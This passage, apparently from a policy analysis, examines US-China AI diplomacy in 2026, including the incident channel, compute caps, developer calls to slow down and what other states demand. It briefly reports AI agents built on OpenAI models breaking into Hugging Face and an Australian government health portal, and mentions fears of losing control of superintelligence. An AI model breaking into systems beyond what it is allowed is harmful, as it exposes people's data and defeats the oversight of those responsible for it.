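The United States and China have stayed in contact since. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China". But work on a memorandum to prevent military accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

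### Collusion, so far mostly in words

Bessent's May plan resembles the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the two countries would act against third parties without accepting any reductions.

The comparison makes the present talks look stronger than they are, though. Washington and Beijing have announced no shared rule on who may have the strongest models, and no joint action comparable to the pressure on South Africa in 1977. The incident channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which helped leaders avoid misreading each other in a crisis but limited nobody's arsenal. The Shenzhen understanding does commit the leaders themselves, but it covers how they use AI in war, and each could honor it while training models of any size.

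Collusion also requires each power to restrain its own side. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, so Bessent was wrong to say in November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. If American officials believe this anyway, they will expect China to do nearly all the restraining. China may do some of it for its own reasons, as its draft ban on exporting hacking tools suggests, but it has no obvious reason to keep doing nearly all of it permanently.

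Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What each capital says about its own limits

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about sharing the lead, but the same attitude would be a problem for verification, because inspectors need owners to give them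 access to data centres.

In Shenzhen, Trump went further and rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Back in Washington, he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". According to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report by Frudd (2026), his condition was that the rules must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These remarks are compatible if he objects mainly to worldwide bodies and expensive rules, which would leave room for a light agreement between the two governments. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly not meet his condition, because it would end the training of new frontier models.

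Beijing's clearest statement came on 14 September, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on companies to slow down. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and called for "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back. But Chinese officials don't dismiss the danger. Around the same time, the country's internet regulator updated its safety framework, in which it warns that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

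Trump's refusal is more informative than Guo's. Guo was responding to a proposal from Amodei, who wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten its chip controls on China. That proposal would have left China further behind, so Guo's refusal is weak evidence of how Beijing would receive a verified limit that bound both countries and came with access to chips. Trump rejected a much wider range of rules, including ones that would bind his rivals.

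A rough inequality shows how much other states' help could change a leader's mind. Let V be what the leader thinks it would lose by accepting limits, L the damage from an AI catastrophe, d the amount by which limits would lower the chance of one, and H the value of the help it would get with enforcement. It accepts if

d × L + H > V

Suppose, purely for illustration, that V = 20 and L = 1,000.

| The leader believes limits would lower the risk by | Help it needs before it accepts |
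|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | More than 20 |
| 1 percentage point | More than 10 |
| 3 percentage points | None |

On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, that the fear of AI taking over was a "hoax". A president who believes that is in the first row, where help from Malaysia and the Netherlands would have to be worth more than everything he gives up. A president in the last row would want limits even if nobody offered to enforce anything. The bargain could change the decision only for a leader between those rows. Even then, H should include only the help that Washington couldn't have got by pressure or payment, since it could get the rest without accepting limits.

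### Developers who want a slower pace

NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* summarises the three proposals in Amodei's September essay: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among developers on safety standards, and more international cooperation. He wanted development to be slow enough for safety work to keep up, and said he was not asking for a halt. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed.

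On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He asked researchers to leave what he called the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

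A company can sensibly ask for a slowdown it would not begin alone, because a common rule stops its rivals from taking its customers. The same rule might also keep newcomers out, and the Global Times accused Amodei of seeking a regulatory monopoly. Still, these executives run several of the companies a cap would bind, so a government that wanted limits could no longer assume that the industry would oppose every limit.

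But the developers' proposals differ from the bargain in their effect on the American lead, the issue that matters most to China. The bargain's equal cap would stop that lead from growing, while the developers' plan to slow down and tighten chip controls is meant to preserve it and possibly widen it. Chinese AI executives have mostly not joined the calls for a slowdown, so a treaty would have less support from companies there.

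### What other states have asked for

In their official positions, governments other than the United States and China put more weight on access to AI and a say in its rules than on restraint by those two countries. If the linkage hypothesis describes AI diplomacy, they should be demanding that restraint, as Mexico and Sweden demanded disarmament in the 1960s.

Access has the broadest support. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, without a vote, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 states sponsored it, so the sponsors must have included most of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. India made wider access to computing power a theme of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

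The United Arab Emirates went beyond asking in May 2025, when it agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology. The two governments announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi at the same time. This is about as close as AI diplomacy has come to the second half of the bargain, and the United States accepted no limits on itself in return. This is only one case, and few states can offer as much money and energy as the Emirates. But it suggests that a state may promise enforcement in return for chips even if the supplier doesn't restrain itself.

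Many states also want a say in how AI is governed. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint an independent scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The panel assesses research but can't make binding decisions. At their July 2025 summit in Brazil, BRICS leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations. Xi Jinping has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which could set rules and help make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

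Washington is working against new bodies of this kind. A White House official said in September that the United States would ask the G20 not to create new institutions for governing AI, and Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (Cotidianul, 2026) reports that the United States has also narrowed the Miami summit's agenda and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

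China courts developing countries by promising them a voice and supplying models that anyone can download. Joining a two-power treaty with strict rules on weights would disappoint many of those governments. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China would share control of the council with the United States alone, and the rules on weights would require Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models.

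The European Union comes nearest to asking for limits on the leaders. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the largest models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such risks. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both exceed that threshold. But a company that meets these requirements may still train a model of any size, and the EU has not offered to enforce anything elsewhere in return for American or Chinese restraint. Britain has been more cautious. Like the United States, it declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but it complained that the text was too vague on global governance and did too little about national security. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, warned at the summit against paralysing AI with regulation.

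States have called for restraint most clearly over weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three opposed. A written, checkable version of the Shenzhen understanding would meet part of that demand and might earn the leaders some goodwill. But it would be a strange basis for asking Malaysia to police its data centres, because it would not limit the training of larger models.

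These governments might value a training cap even though their diplomats haven't asked for one, because diplomats ask for what they think they can get. But the governments also want access to stronger models, which a cap would delay. Limits on the leaders could therefore lower R, the reward for joining in the earlier inequality for an enforcing state, unless the agreement also shared out the AI it permitted.

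### What could change their minds

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was speaking of military AI. Many people expect the same of AI in general, but this is conjecture. The break-in at Hugging Face came two months before Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel, and neither accepted limits afterwards. But nobody died in the break-in, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a disaster.

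A disaster might also make a government less willing to accept limits. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Suppose an attack using a Chinese model killed many people, and an American president who had seen no benefit in limits now believed they would lower the risk by 3 percentage points. With the numbers above, d × L would rise from 0 to 30. But if the attack also convinced him that the harm from falling behind would be 60 instead of 20, he would still refuse unless other states' help was worth more than 30. An accident in an American or Chinese laboratory, with no enemy to blame, seems more likely to increase support for limits.

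A shrinking American lead could also affect whether governments want a bargain, though it is hard to say how. Bessent thinks China talks because it is behind, so it might become less willing as it catches up. But Leopoldo Nuti credits strategic parity for the superpowers' cooperation during the Cold War, which suggests that a smaller lead might make a bargain more likely.

The testing exchange that Bessent described in November may be the most practical way to change opinion. Trump has said that critics of AI are playing into the hands of political opponents, or of China. He would find that harder to say if American and Chinese testers ran the same tests on their own countries' models and both found something alarming. Other governments would also need to see the results, but nothing announced so far includes those governments. Even Australia, which says that an American company's agent broke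 into its health data, is not part of the channel for reporting such incidents.
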